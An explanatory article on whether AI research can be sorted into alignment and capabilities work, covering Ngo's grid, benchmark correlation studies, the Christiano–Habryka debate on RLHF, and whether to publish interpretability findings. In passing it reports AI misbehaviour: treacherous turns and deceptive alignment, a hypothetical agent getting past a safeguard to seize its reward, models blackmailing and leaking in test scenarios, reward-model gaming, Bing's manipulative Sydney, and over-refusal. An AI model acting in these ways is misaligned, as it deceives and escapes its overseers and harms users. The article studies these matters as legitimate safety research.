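# Can AI research be sorted into alignment work and capabilities work?

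## What the two labels mean, and the positions on whether research can carry them

An AI model's alignment is how closely its goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. Its capabilities are the tasks it can do, whatever its goals. People who worry about advanced AI often apply these words to research too. Alignment research is work meant to make AI systems better aligned, and capabilities research is work meant to make them more powerful. Whether research divides this way has been disputed for years, mostly on LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is a regular topic, and on its technical offshoot, the Alignment Forum.

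People want to sort AI research into alignment work and capabilities work because they see the two as being in a race. On this view, earlier AI systems posed no threat to human survival because they were not capable enough. A plan from GPT-4 was likely to contain a bad flaw, and the chess and Go program AlphaZero had no information that it ran on a computer somebody could switch off. Companies are working hard to add the missing abilities. If they succeed before anyone learns how to make a powerful system care about people, the result could be catastrophe, so every finding that speeds up AI leaves less time for safety research. When safety work speeds up AI as a side effect, the speed-up is usually called a capabilities externality. Governments now use the language of a race too. According to the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Singapore convened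 researchers in May 2026 to drive investment in safety research, so that it keeps pace with advances in capabilities.

Two lines of work come up often in the dispute because each seems to fit both labels. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Developers collect judgements about which answers are better, train a second model (the reward model) to predict those judgements, and then adjust the first model until its answers score well. Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network, and mechanistic interpretability tries to identify the network's computations. This research might help researchers catch a model pursuing a hidden goal, but it might also help them build a better model.

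### Three positions

People who think the distinction is real usually define alignment strictly. In one LessWrong discussion, a participant reserved "alignment" for methods that keep working once AI is much more capable than people and human organisations. Under that definition the distinction looks sharp, since civilisation is getting good at making AI powerful and has made little progress on making it care. The same writer pointed to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had worked on the problem for about 20 years and thought it might succeed with another three or four decades. Little current work meets this definition. RLHF doesn't if, as people in this camp expect, it stops working on systems that can outwit their raters. A 2026 retrospective, *did the alignment community underestimate its power*, lists among the field's present mistakes "alignment research"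 that closely resembles maximising capabilities, especially building automated alignment researchers.

A milder version of this position defines alignment by what an AI is trying to do. Faster chips, better training algorithms and the Transformer architecture then count only as capabilities progress. Finding a reward function that would make an AI honest and kind is an alignment problem, and a company could make money without solving it, since high-functioning sociopaths show that competence does not require compassion. A critic replied that GPT-4 does what its users want more often than GPT-3 did, mainly because it used more computing power, so the chips improved alignment too. The defender answered that researchers should set aside any problem that companies will solve anyway and work on the rest. That is sensible advice, but it changes the test from the subject of the research to its counterfactual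 effect, which is the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it.

The second position is that useful safety work is dual-use, meaning that it makes AI both safer and more powerful sooner. The simplest argument for this starts from the definitions. The programmers of a chess program intend it to win, so a version that wins more often is more capable and also closer to their intentions. An example from practice is debate between AI systems, which a team at OpenAI proposed as a safety method in 2018 and which also raised accuracy on an image-classification task. The first obstacle listed in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* is that alignment and capabilities are likely intertwined.

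The third position is that most projects do some alignment work and some capabilities work, in different proportions. Researchers who hold it tend to defend a project by arguing that it advances capabilities but advances alignment more. This kind of argument prompted *a note about differential technological development*. A commenter on the note objected that most of the ways such work could help alignment have not happened yet, so people can conclude that whatever they are doing is good on net.

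### Ngo's objections

*Defining alignment research* (2024), by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, gives the most systematic case against sorting research by its effects. Ngo accepts "capabilities" and "alignment" as terms for describing AIs. In language models, performance on many tasks tends to rise together, so it makes sense to speak of a model's general capabilities. A network may also come to pursue goals represented inside it, so it makes sense to ask whether those goals match anyone's values. His three objections are to applying the terms to research.

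He argues first that nobody can reliably predict what a piece of research will do. Great research links fields in ways that become apparent only along the way, as when Darwin's barnacles and finches led to principles that govern all life. Ngo gives five examples from AI:

- RLHF makes language models more obedient, and also better at carrying out tasks coherently.
- Scalable oversight, which helps people supervise work they could not check unaided, catches misbehaviour. It will probably also matter for producing good synthetic training data.
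- Interpretability lets researchers inspect a model's cognition, and also draw more capable behaviour out of it by manipulating its internal activations.
- Techniques for eliciting latent knowledge, meaning what a model has learned but does not report, could bring out facts about protein folding now buried in the weights of the biology model AlphaFold.
- MIRI kept its work on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed agents, secret because it thought the results might advance capabilities.

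These examples vary considerably in strength. RLHF had already changed commercial products when Ngo wrote, though how far it sped up AI is disputed. The examples of oversight and latent knowledge are forecasts, and the one about MIRI is a reported worry. Together they make it hard to believe that there is a category of safety work with no side effects, but they don't show that all safety work has side effects of the same size.

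The second objection is that researchers who could predict the effects would still disagree about which ones are good. The harder someone thinks alignment is, the more of the existing research they consider useless or harmful. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI puts most of it in that category. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, has defended research on RLHF and on language-model agents. In the comments under his own post, Ngo wrote that Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher, had done more than almost anyone to benefit alignment, while another participant called Olah's work interesting but close to irrelevant to alignment.

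Ngo's third point is that most machine-learning research is neither alignment nor capabilities work. It is what he calls applications research, which improves performance in some narrow domain and is unlikely to generalise far. Comparing the number of "alignment researchers" with the number of "capabilities researchers" is therefore very misleading.

One commenter proposed sorting research by its aim rather than its effects, so that alignment research is research whose goal is mainly to make AIs aligned. This is practical because people usually know their own aims and will state them. Ngo replied that the definition would count training a frontier model as alignment research if someone did it to study the model's safety. He added that readers could not tell which kind of research a paper was without looking into the author's beliefs, and he worried that funders would reward people for professing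 the right beliefs. The commenter agreed that grants should not depend on intentions, and wanted only to urge individuals towards more useful work.

### A grid in place of two labels

Ngo gives up on sorting research case by case and instead identifies two traits that make research valuable for preventing misalignment. The first is attention to the worst case. Most machine-learning research improves average performance, but the misbehaviour that matters most may be very rare and may occur mainly when a model expects nobody to notice. The second is a scientific approach, especially the study of cognition. Ngo borrows the terms "behaviourist" and "cognitivist" from psychology, where behaviourists held that science could study only outward behaviour and cognitivists later brought back the study of mental states. For Ngo, the core of the alignment problem is that a model's behaviour does not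 directly reveal its motives.

The two traits form a grid. Its columns run from average-case through pessimistic-case to worst-case research, and its rows run from engineering through behaviourist science to cognitivist science. Scaling, the training of ever larger models, is average-case engineering, in the top left corner. RLHF is pessimistic-case engineering, in the middle of the top row. Agent foundations is worst-case cognitivist science, in the bottom right corner. Ngo redefines capabilities research as work near the top left corner and alignment research as work near the bottom right, with a spectrum between them. His position is close to the view that the two kinds of research differ in degree.

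The grid places RLHF, the case people most want settled, somewhere in between. A more serious difficulty is that agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability lie in or next to the alignment corner, yet both fields also supply examples for Ngo's list of safety work that may advance capabilities. So a place in that corner is a reason to think that research suits the alignment problem, but not that it won't speed up AI progress. The placements also depend on judgement, as Ngo admits. He files adversarial robustness under engineering because the best available fixes are hacky, even though there is rigorous science on adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model fail). He also agreed in the comments that a project's place on the spectrum should depend partly on whether it is feasible.

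A later reviewer of the post liked the approach but proposed different axes. The reviewer would replace the cognitivist/behaviourist axis with whether research explains an underlying mechanism or only registers a pattern, since a study can look inside a model and still find only that tweaking some parameter helps. The reviewer would also replace the worst-case/average-case axis with a distinction between robust methods, for use when even one failure is unacceptable, and fragile ones that people can repair after each failure. The other two axes are whether the work deals with the human side of alignment as well as the AI, given that people are confused about their own preferences, and whether its claims are mathematically precise.

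The reviewer grants that robust, mechanistic work also helps capabilities, but argues that shallow and fragile methods are often enough to make AI more powerful and unlikely to be enough to align it. Ngo's grid needs this argument. If it is right, the deeper work is the better choice even when both kinds advance capabilities. The premise is plausible for systems where one failure would be fatal, but less convincing to someone who expects a long series of correctable mistakes.

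### Whose hands the work falls into

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who has followed debates about existential risk for some fifteen years, disputes the assumption made so far that the effects of research follow from its content. He thinks no technical advance is safe in itself, because whether it helps or harms depends on who uses it and how. An obedient AI will help a user build an unsafe one, and a truthful AI will answer that user's questions. Critch thinks advances in alignment almost always shorten timelines (the time until AI is powerful enough to transform or endanger society), because companies can ship a system sooner once it does what customers want.

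Critch does not conclude that such advances are bad, since some ways of arriving sooner could be safer. For instance, delay might let a surplus of computing power build up that a later system could suddenly exploit. He asks researchers to think through how particular people will use their ideas. He bases his view on long observation and offers no data. If he is right, the same paper could deserve different labels in different years.

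The argument also uses "dual-use" in a second sense, familiar from weapons research, in which a tool built for good ends also serves bad ones. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, apply this sense to alignment methods, which they think work the same way whatever the purpose. A developer can use RLHF to instil a government's preferences by choosing sympathetic raters, and the training that stops a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from discussing a massacre. Their main evidence comes from China, where the internet regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must decline, about half of them concerning political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. They also discuss private interests, citing Elon Musk's public interventions to change the answers of his company's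 model, Grok.

Ball and Hackemann ask for better auditing, competition between models and more thought about misuse, but they do not want alignment research to stop. Their concern is separate from the concern about speed, because work with no capabilities externality can still do harm. For example, a list of forbidden questions adds very little to a model's power, but a censor could use it almost unchanged.

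### Sorting by measurement

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tried to replace this kind of argument with statistics. The title is their term for passing off capabilities gains as safety progress. They asked whether safety benchmarks, the standard sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to test models for safety, measure anything beyond a model's general capability.

They began with 12 capabilities benchmarks, covering areas such as mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They rescaled the results so that every benchmark had the same mean and spread, then used principal component analysis to find the single weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most. A model's value on that combination is its capabilities score. This score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in results among 26 chat models, and 78.3% among 27 base models, which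 have not had chat training. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85 and the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

The last step was to rank the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and to compute the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. For comparison, the capabilities benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.4 as low. These are some of their results for chat models, scored so that higher always means safer:

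| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities score |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts, used in oversight experiments | 0.888 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.822 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoidance of common misconceptions | 0.812 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, as a proxy for human preference | 0.787 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, used in oversight experiments | 0.777 |
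| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 0.332 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social stereotypes | 0.285 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resistance to prompts that try to get round safeguards | −0.314 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Restraint from harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.499 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.668 |
| WMDP, biology | Absence of knowledge useful for weapons | −0.875 |

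Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capabilities. Sometimes the result depended on the formula used to measure a property. Calibration, for example, is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure of it, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy, while another, root-mean-square calibration error, had a correlation of only 0.201. The Brier score's formula explains the difference. If *c* is the model's stated confidence and *p* is the share of answers it gets right at that confidence, the score is the average of (*p* − *c*)² plus the average of *p*(1 − *p*). The first term is calibration error, and the second shrinks as the model approaches perfect accuracy, regardless of its calibration.

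These results partly agree with Ngo's grid. Resistance to jailbreaks, a worst-case property, does not automatically improve as models get stronger, while the quality of ordinary conversation mostly does. But Ren and colleagues also found that older adversarial tests built from fixed sets of tricky text correlate closely with capabilities (0.815 for one of them, ANLI), so testing a worst-case property does not guarantee that a benchmark measures something separate from capabilities. They take such surprises as grounds for dismissing alignment theory as a guide to research, which goes further than the data. Their correlations show that verbal arguments predict benchmark behaviour poorly, but do not test whether those arguments identify research that lowers risk.

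The method has a more basic limit for sorting research, which is that it compares finished models rather than research projects. A high correlation means that stronger models score better, but the correlation, whether high or low, doesn't show whether a technique invented to raise the score would also make models stronger. Ren and colleagues note that the Brier score may isolate calibration well when researchers compare techniques on one fixed model, which is much closer to what a research project does. Even that experiment would miss the routes that worry Critch, through products and the people who build on published ideas. The oversight results need particular care because researchers chose GPQA for its hard questions, to test whether people can supervise a system that knows more than they do, so it is no surprise that stronger models answer more of them correctly.

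Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) partly confirmed this picture in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, which ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capabilities benchmarks than with others of their own kind, though for privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation was negative, with stronger models doing worse. Refusal of harmful requests and over-refusal of harmless ones were distinct properties, and models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. These patterns held for models released before and after October 2024. Whether two benchmarks both used a language model as judge predicted their similarity better than whether they were meant to measure the same thing. Some of the apparent boundary between safety and capabilities may therefore come from differences between kinds of test.

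Small samples can also mislead. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested AI agents, which act through software tools, and at first saw a trade-off between two safety measures, which correlated at −0.64 across seven models. Across 18 models the correlation was +0.02. Models with more general knowledge did better at ordinary tasks (a correlation of +0.60). In a first panel of 21 models, they also did more blackmail and leaking in fictional scenarios (general knowledge correlated at −0.44 with avoiding these behaviors). This correlation weakened to −0.16 in a panel of 40, though the change could be chance. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) mentions preliminary evidence from several other benchmarks that more capable agents are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own.

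The finding by Wang and colleagues most relevant to the dispute is that models with similar knowledge scores differed in safety from one company to another. Company accounted for a sizeable share of the differences in safety that remained after adjusting for knowledge, so something besides raw capability affects the safety scores. It could be safety research, the choice of training data, or how cautious a company wants its product to be, and comparing finished models cannot separate their effects.

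## How much RLHF sped up AI

RLHF was Ngo's first example of safety work with side effects, and the one whose side effect people have tried to quantify. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected in the comments that RLHF had made ChatGPT a commercial success and so brought a great deal of money into AI. They disagreed mainly about how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT and how soon someone else would have developed RLHF anyway.

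### Why Christiano worked on it

Christiano first wrote about the idea in 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to train it on people's judgements of what its actions would lead to. He expected simple versions to have problems, because consequences are hard to judge and a model might behave well only until it could overpower its overseers, which alignment researchers call a treacherous turn. He wanted to work on fixes, but before 2017 most researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they were not interested in the deeper problems.

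In 2017 Christiano joined OpenAI full-time. He considered simulating the human feedback with an algorithm, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use real people. The project went surprisingly well, and a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 bits of human feedback. A language-model prototype that year looked too weak to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in 2017, started a larger team in 2018, and it finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. Christiano later took over the team and helped develop the method until it seemed ready for production. Some of his colleagues began applying it to OpenAI's products, and he left at the start of 2021.

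Christiano thinks this work was valuable mainly because researchers need basic solutions before they can make progress on harder problems. Few people will work on a speculative flaw in RLHF if nobody has built RLHF or seen the flaw. More ambitious proposals also need the same components. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue before a human judge, and they still have to be trained on the judge's expensive verdicts. The work also taught alignment researchers how to turn theory into working systems. He contrasts this practical experience with Yudkowsky's habit of dismissing plans as too complicated to work in practice, and argues that some of those plans are not much more complex than RLHF with AI assistants helping the raters.

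### Objections about safety

Some critics say that RLHF covers up problems because it trains a model to avoid only what looks bad. Bad behavior that looks fine can remain, and researchers have fewer symptoms to study. Christiano replies that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or give a model a weak overseer and have a stronger one check the results. He thinks RLHF makes it easier to produce realistic examples of a model misleading its raters. He also doubts that companies without RLHF would look for deeper fixes, because they could try many cruder patches first.

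Others think RLHF is less safe than imitation, where a model copies examples of good behaviour, or than prompting a model that has only learned to predict text. One commenter argued that a pure text predictor stays close to the world its text came from, while RLHF distorts the model's picture of the world in ways that are hard to foresee. Christiano answered that almost all the distortions people cite also appear after supervised fine-tuning, or further training on example answers. The evidence in the comments mostly supports him. A well-known post about models losing variety in their answers studied a model that OpenAI trained without reinforcement learning. An Anthropic paper found that RLHF models said they preferred not to be shut down, but it found much the same in large models without RLHF.

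Christiano concedes that imitation is safer in one way. A model that copies people won't deliberately do what they wouldn't, while a model trained for reward may find a creative and harmful way to get it. He suspects that the difference in danger between equally useful models is small, but says that only experiments could settle the question.

The objection he takes most seriously is that training on human evaluations cannot work at all for powerful AI. If that were true, most of the benefits he claims would not be real. He doesn't find the case for this convincing, because almost all the arguments apply only to AI above human level, and it isn't clear how far above. He also thinks existing arguments make deceptive alignment, where a model only pretends to share its trainers' goals, plausible but not 90% likely. People who define alignment strictly will probably reject this reply, and will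 then see little benefit to weigh against the downsides of RLHF.

Christiano still warns against assuming that progress on RLHF is automatically progress on alignment. He thinks each project needs an argument that it addresses an important failure, such as one that occurs very rarely or one in which a model doesn't report information it has. He would also like to see small laboratory examples of treacherous turns. A commenter worried that even these could advance capabilities. Suppose researchers want to watch an agent seize control of the source of its own reward, but their first safeguard stops it. They add a reward for exploring, and the agent eventually learns enough to get past the safeguard. The researchers have produced a treacherous turn, but they have also shown that rewarding exploration makes agents more competent. Christiano replied that researchers should produce such examples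 by giving a weak system the motive for a treacherous turn, rather than by looking for new capabilities.

### Profit, taxes and overhang

Habryka objected that RLHF makes AI more useful and profitable, which brings dangerous capabilities sooner. Christiano answered that RLHF was not yet important to companies' income, because imitation worked nearly as well, and that other people would have adopted it anyway as it became more important. In general, he expects safety research to account for a small part of AI progress, since safety researchers are a small share of the field and aren't trying to speed up progress. He allows that the details of a particular case could change this conclusion.

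He also thinks it is unwise to slow AI down by leaving it bad at doing what people want. He compares this to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public opposes new ones. That is a poor way to reduce the harm taxes do, though it might make sense for someone who only wants lower taxes. Similarly, an AI that ignores its users' wishes may sell badly, but if powerful AI is coming anyway, people will have to live with a worse version.

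He thinks overhang cancels most of the benefit of delaying AI progress. If researchers avoid RLHF, people will underestimate what AI systems can do for longer, so progress will be slower at first, then faster and more abrupt when people realise their mistake. He would also rather that training the first transformative AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because a field that already spends heavily has less room to increase its spending suddenly. The timing matters to him because he expects most effective safety work to happen when researchers have systems that are close to dangerous and can study deception in them directly.

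ChatGPT is some evidence for the first part of this argument. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, says the same basic models had been available to software developers for almost a year before ChatGPT came out. So the public was underestimating them. But closing that gap set off what Heaven calls a gold rush, and the overhang argument works only if a later rush would have been worse. One commenter asked whether it would be better for people to discover the gap and then decide collectively not to rush. Christiano assumes they would rush anyway.

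### From ten billion dollars to a few weeks

Habryka guessed that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He credited at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. Christiano at first found the $10 billion figure unreasonable because many other things had influenced investment, including GPT-3, better chips and decisions at Google. If each got this much credit, he argued, the total would far exceed the variation to be explained.

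Habryka reasoned from total AI investment in 2023, which he put at $200–500 billion. He guessed that this total could vary by about 50% depending on the year, and attributed about half of the variation to how well AI products did. That half comes to $50–125 billion, and $10 billion is 8–20% of it.

Christiano replied that he hadn't realised how broadly Habryka was defining AI investment. On that definition $10 billion is an increase of only 2–5%, which he could probably accept. He also corrected his own objection. When causes are independent, their variances (the squares of their typical effects) add up, not the effects themselves. A hundred independent causes, each with a typical effect of $10 billion, would therefore make investment typically differ by $100 billion from what people expect, since 100 × 10² = 100².

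Another commenter thought the investment total was much too high and guessed $50 billion for the major companies in 2023. If Habryka's percentages still hold, the smaller total lowers the amount attributed to ChatGPT to $1–2.5 billion, but its share is still 2–5%.

Habryka thought that the money ChatGPT attracted would speed up AI three to five times as much per dollar as other AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. As an illustration, the table applies this multiplier to Christiano's estimate, though neither Habryka nor Christiano made that calculation.

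| Cause | Whose estimate | How much sooner powerful AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's own work, 2017–2020 | Christiano | A few days |
| 2–5% more AI investment, in one year only | Christiano | Less than 1 week |
| 2–5% more AI investment | Christiano | 1–2 weeks |
| The same increase, with Habryka's multiplier of 3–5 | Illustrative | 3–10 weeks |
| The ChatGPT release as a whole | Christiano | 1–4 weeks |
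| The ChatGPT release as a whole | Habryka | 8–16 weeks |

Habryka's figure is higher than the illustrative one partly because he included a small chance that ChatGPT made a huge difference to the race, and partly because he expected investment to attract more investment. If RLHF deserves at least half the credit, his estimate implies that it brought powerful AI at least four to eight weeks closer.

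The figure for Christiano's own work comes from a footnote he added to the post long afterwards. He "wildly" guessed that he was among the 100 people who had accelerated AI most in those years, though not the top 10, and that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent (0.3% of four years is about four days).

These numbers are all guesses, and nobody in the exchange had a tested way to convert investment into time. Still, both men ended up talking about weeks or a few months, so they were closer than their argument first suggested. Habryka was also worried about regulation, which he expected to become much harder with Microsoft and Google both racing. Another commenter thought large companies might welcome regulation, since they could afford costs that would hold back smaller competitors.

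### What ChatGPT owed to RLHF

Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it by supervised learning on good conversations. Habryka disagreed and called this the likely crux of their disagreement. He thought OpenAI would have had a much harder time producing the training data, and a harder time stopping the model from saying controversial things, which he considered the biggest problem with earlier chatbots.

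Christiano's main evidence came from two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI trained the first by supervised learning on outputs that human reviewers had rated highly, and the second by reinforcement learning against a reward model, which is RLHF in the narrow sense. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the second was only modestly better. One user who had worked with OpenAI's models most days for a year saw a big improvement from the original GPT-3 to 002 and a less clear one from 002 to 003. Another had found 002 unimpressive in conversation and ChatGPT much better from its release.

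OpenAI may have trained 002 and 003 on different data, which weakens the comparison. The original GPT-3 had a different base model from both, so the big improvement from GPT-3 to 002 may have had little to do with fine-tuning. The more serious problem is that 002 had already learned from human ratings, so comparing it with 003 shows what reinforcement learning added, but not what human feedback added.

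Average quality may also be the wrong comparison, because a company deciding whether to release a chatbot may care more about its worst answers. Facebook had just taken its Galactica model offline after it generated false research (techyes, *Chatgpt openai history two year anniversary*, 2024), which was a warning to OpenAI's staff.

Christiano gave more weight to ChatGPT being a conversational assistant that ordinary people could easily use. Its makers partly agree. John Schulman, who according to Manke led the reinforcement learning team that developed ChatGPT, told Heaven that its scores on standard benchmarks were not substantially different from those of earlier models, but that it was more accessible and usable. In January 2022, OpenAI had released InstructGPT, which it trained in a very similar way. That model caused no comparable excitement, so human feedback was not enough by itself.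 But OpenAI never pitched InstructGPT to the public, so its reception doesn't show that a public chatbot would have succeeded without human feedback. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that ChatGPT had learned to refuse many requests through its training on human preferences. This supports Habryka, since refusals are part of the control he thought supervised learning would struggle to provide.

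The most direct evidence on this dispute came in 2024, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Schulman whether anybody could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Schulman thought that someone with access to GPT-3.5 could have made something "decently close", but not with a single round of training on human-written answers. It would have taken several rounds, with people editing the model's own outputs, which he said "looks a bit more like RL". So Christiano was probably right that OpenAI could have done without reinforcement learning, and Habryka was right that the alternative would have taken a lot of work. Schulman also said that the chat format made training easier, because the people rating answers knew intuitively how a helpful robot should behave. The format and the feedback therefore helped each other, which makes it hard to divide the credit between them.

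Habryka thought he had found a test case in February 2023, when Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine. Users soon shared conversations in which the chatbot, codenamed Sydney, became hostile or manipulative. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had taken an early GPT-4 and hurriedly fine-tuned it on sample conversations, without RLHF. Habryka concluded that the next best method after RLHF had produced a system that was not commercially viable.

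Microsoft has since confirmed that Sydney ran on an early version of GPT-4. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about releasing it without more training. It is less certain that Sydney had no RLHF, because the *New Yorker* reported that Microsoft used RLHF on its version of GPT-4 but did not make clear whether this was before or after the launch.

Even if Sydney had no RLHF, it is a poor test of what supervised training can do. Microsoft was in a hurry, and the chatbot could read live search results, including stories about its own behaviour. One commenter noted that it repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, although neither of those models had RLHF. This suggests that Sydney's supervised training was bad. Habryka predicted that Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix Sydney. If the training that the *New Yorker* described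 came after the launch, Microsoft did turn to RLHF, but that doesn't show that RLHF was necessary.

### Whether someone else would have done it

Christiano was sure that someone would have developed RLHF sooner or later, and named Schulman as a likely candidate. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning, and later told Patel that he and his team had moved to language models after GPT-3. Habryka was not persuaded, because he thought Schulman cared about safety and might have stayed away from RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would help to commercialise AI. He wanted examples of RLHF teams at organisations without ties to Christiano, but the only company besides OpenAI that he knew had its own RLHF system was Anthropic, where many of the staff had come from OpenAI. He said that a year and a half had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT without anyone else doing RLHF, but the gap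 was actually about two and a half years, which makes his point stronger.

The effect of not releasing ChatGPT is easier to estimate than the effect of not having RLHF. Some OpenAI staff wanted to wait for GPT-4, as techyes reports. GPT-4 had finished its main training in August 2022, and OpenAI released it in March 2023, so waiting would probably have delayed the public's discovery of chatbots by about four months. This estimate doesn't show how long the delay would have been without RLHF, because OpenAI also used human feedback to train GPT-4.

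Schulman has also said, according to TeamDay's *John Schulman*, that with full hindsight a few people could probably have reached GPT-3.5's level in 2018 or 2019. If so, the field lacked knowledge more than money or chips, and a few people with the right ideas could have changed the timing a lot. That fits Habryka's view of technology better than Christiano's. Christiano said he generally gives more weight to fundamentals, while Habryka sees more chance and contingency.

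Another commenter argued that Christiano's work either made no difference, because other people would have developed RLHF anyway, or did harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano replied that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters". Otherwise, he said, scaling up language models would be harmless too, since someone else would have done it eventually. Even if RLHF did advance capabilities, the work could still have been good overall if its benefits outweighed that harm.

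This answers the dilemma, but it doesn't show that the work was good on balance, because having RLHF earlier helped companies as well as safety researchers. The benefit to safety had to outweigh the harm from speeding up AI. Christiano thinks it did, because his team developed RLHF before it was commercially important.

What Christiano learned later weakens this argument. He had expected debate and similar methods to start giving interesting results on models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but he was off by about two orders of magnitude. Most of the research that built on RLHF didn't work well on GPT-3 either. Safety researchers could therefore have studied methods that work on small models while they waited for someone else to develop RLHF. Christiano considers this the most compelling argument against his work having had much impact. He thinks the best argument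 that safety researchers did harm is that they helped train language models in the first place, not that they worked on RLHF.

Later developments somewhat support the claim that RLHF was bound to happen. In August 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called RLHF's reward model "just a vibe check" (quoted in Willison, 2024). A model quickly learns to game it, so developers can't run the training for long. Karpathy added that nobody had yet convincingly shown "actual RL" on a language model in an open domain at scale.

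The following month OpenAI released o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published its method for training R1, which relied heavily on rewarding correct answers in mathematics and programming. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers then became a standard part of training leading models.

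This makes it likely that companies would eventually have used reinforcement learning on language models even with no interest in safety, because it made the models better at valuable work. It is weaker evidence that they would have used RLHF, since a program can check whether code runs without anyone collecting human judgements. The companies that developed the newer methods also already had years of experience with RLHF, so we can't tell from their success how long they would have taken without it.

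## Interpretability, and whether to publish it

RLHF was already part of a popular product when Christiano and Habryka argued about it. People argued about interpretability before it had done much for anyone, so the practical question was whether researchers who work out how a neural network does something should publish it. Ngo places interpretability in or near the alignment corner of his grid, but it could also make AI more powerful.

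Interpretability research could advance capabilities in two ways. Understanding why current networks work might suggest a better architecture (the layout of a network's parts) or training method. Developers might also use interpretability tools to see what a model has learned and change it.

### The hippo papers

The clearest case of an insight leading to an architecture starts with induction heads, which researchers at Anthropic studied in 2022. These are small mechanisms inside a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts that the same word will follow it again. If a novel has mentioned Mrs Dalloway and the model has just read another "Mrs", an induction head makes "Dalloway" more likely. The researchers had indirect evidence that induction heads account for most of a large model's ability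 to pick up patterns from the text it is given.

In December 2022 another group published an architecture called H3, short for Hungry Hungry Hippos. A LessWrong post, *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* (2023), describes the link. A transformer's attention layers compare every word with every other, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the computation. H3 relies instead on a state space model, which carries a running summary through the text. Its computation grows roughly with *n* log *n* for a text of *n* words, so doubling the text slightly more than doubles the computation.

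Such models were weak at recall. The H3 researchers tested this by giving a model a list of pairs, then showing it one item again and asking for its partner. They sketched how a small attention model could do this and credited the induction-heads paper for the idea. The Hyena researchers, whose architecture built on H3, said their work would not have been possible without interpretability research, among other things.

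Interpretability has helped people design new architectures, but it is less clear whether this has mattered. The writer of the LessWrong post thought neither paper would shorten timelines much, but took the risks of publishing more seriously because of them. Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher, replied that people had credited interpretability with advances before and that, as far as he knew, none had contributed to state-of-the-art models. Almost all attempts to build extra structure into networks stop helping as the networks get bigger. Chan didn't find this completely reassuring. So few advances last that each failure tells us little, and an advance that did last could have a very large effect.

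We also can't tell from the acknowledgements how long H3 would have taken without Anthropic's paper. Recall is an obvious thing to want from a language model, so someone might have tested for it anyway.

### Reasons to publish and reasons to wait

Worry about H3 was one reason Chan and Marius Hobbhahn wrote *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (April 2023). They asked to what extent interpretability findings can increase capabilities faster than alignment, and what researchers should do about it.

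Their case for publishing starts from the claim that alignment is hard and probably needs many people building on one another's work. Newcomers can't read privately circulated documents, and they need publications of their own to get noticed. Researchers also check their work more carefully when they expect strangers to read it. Interpretability is less speculative than most safety research, so it suits academic conferences better, and papers on it may interest people who have never thought about alignment.

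One argument against publishing is that most readers of machine-learning papers care more about capabilities than alignment, and nobody can take a finding back once it is online. Good interpretability tools could also speed up ordinary development, because a team that can check whether a model has learned a concept can adjust its fine-tuning and try again sooner. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of very few capability gains from interpretability, but they thought this might only mean that the field was not yet advanced enough to be useful for anything. They expected its value for capabilities to grow in proportion to its value for safety.

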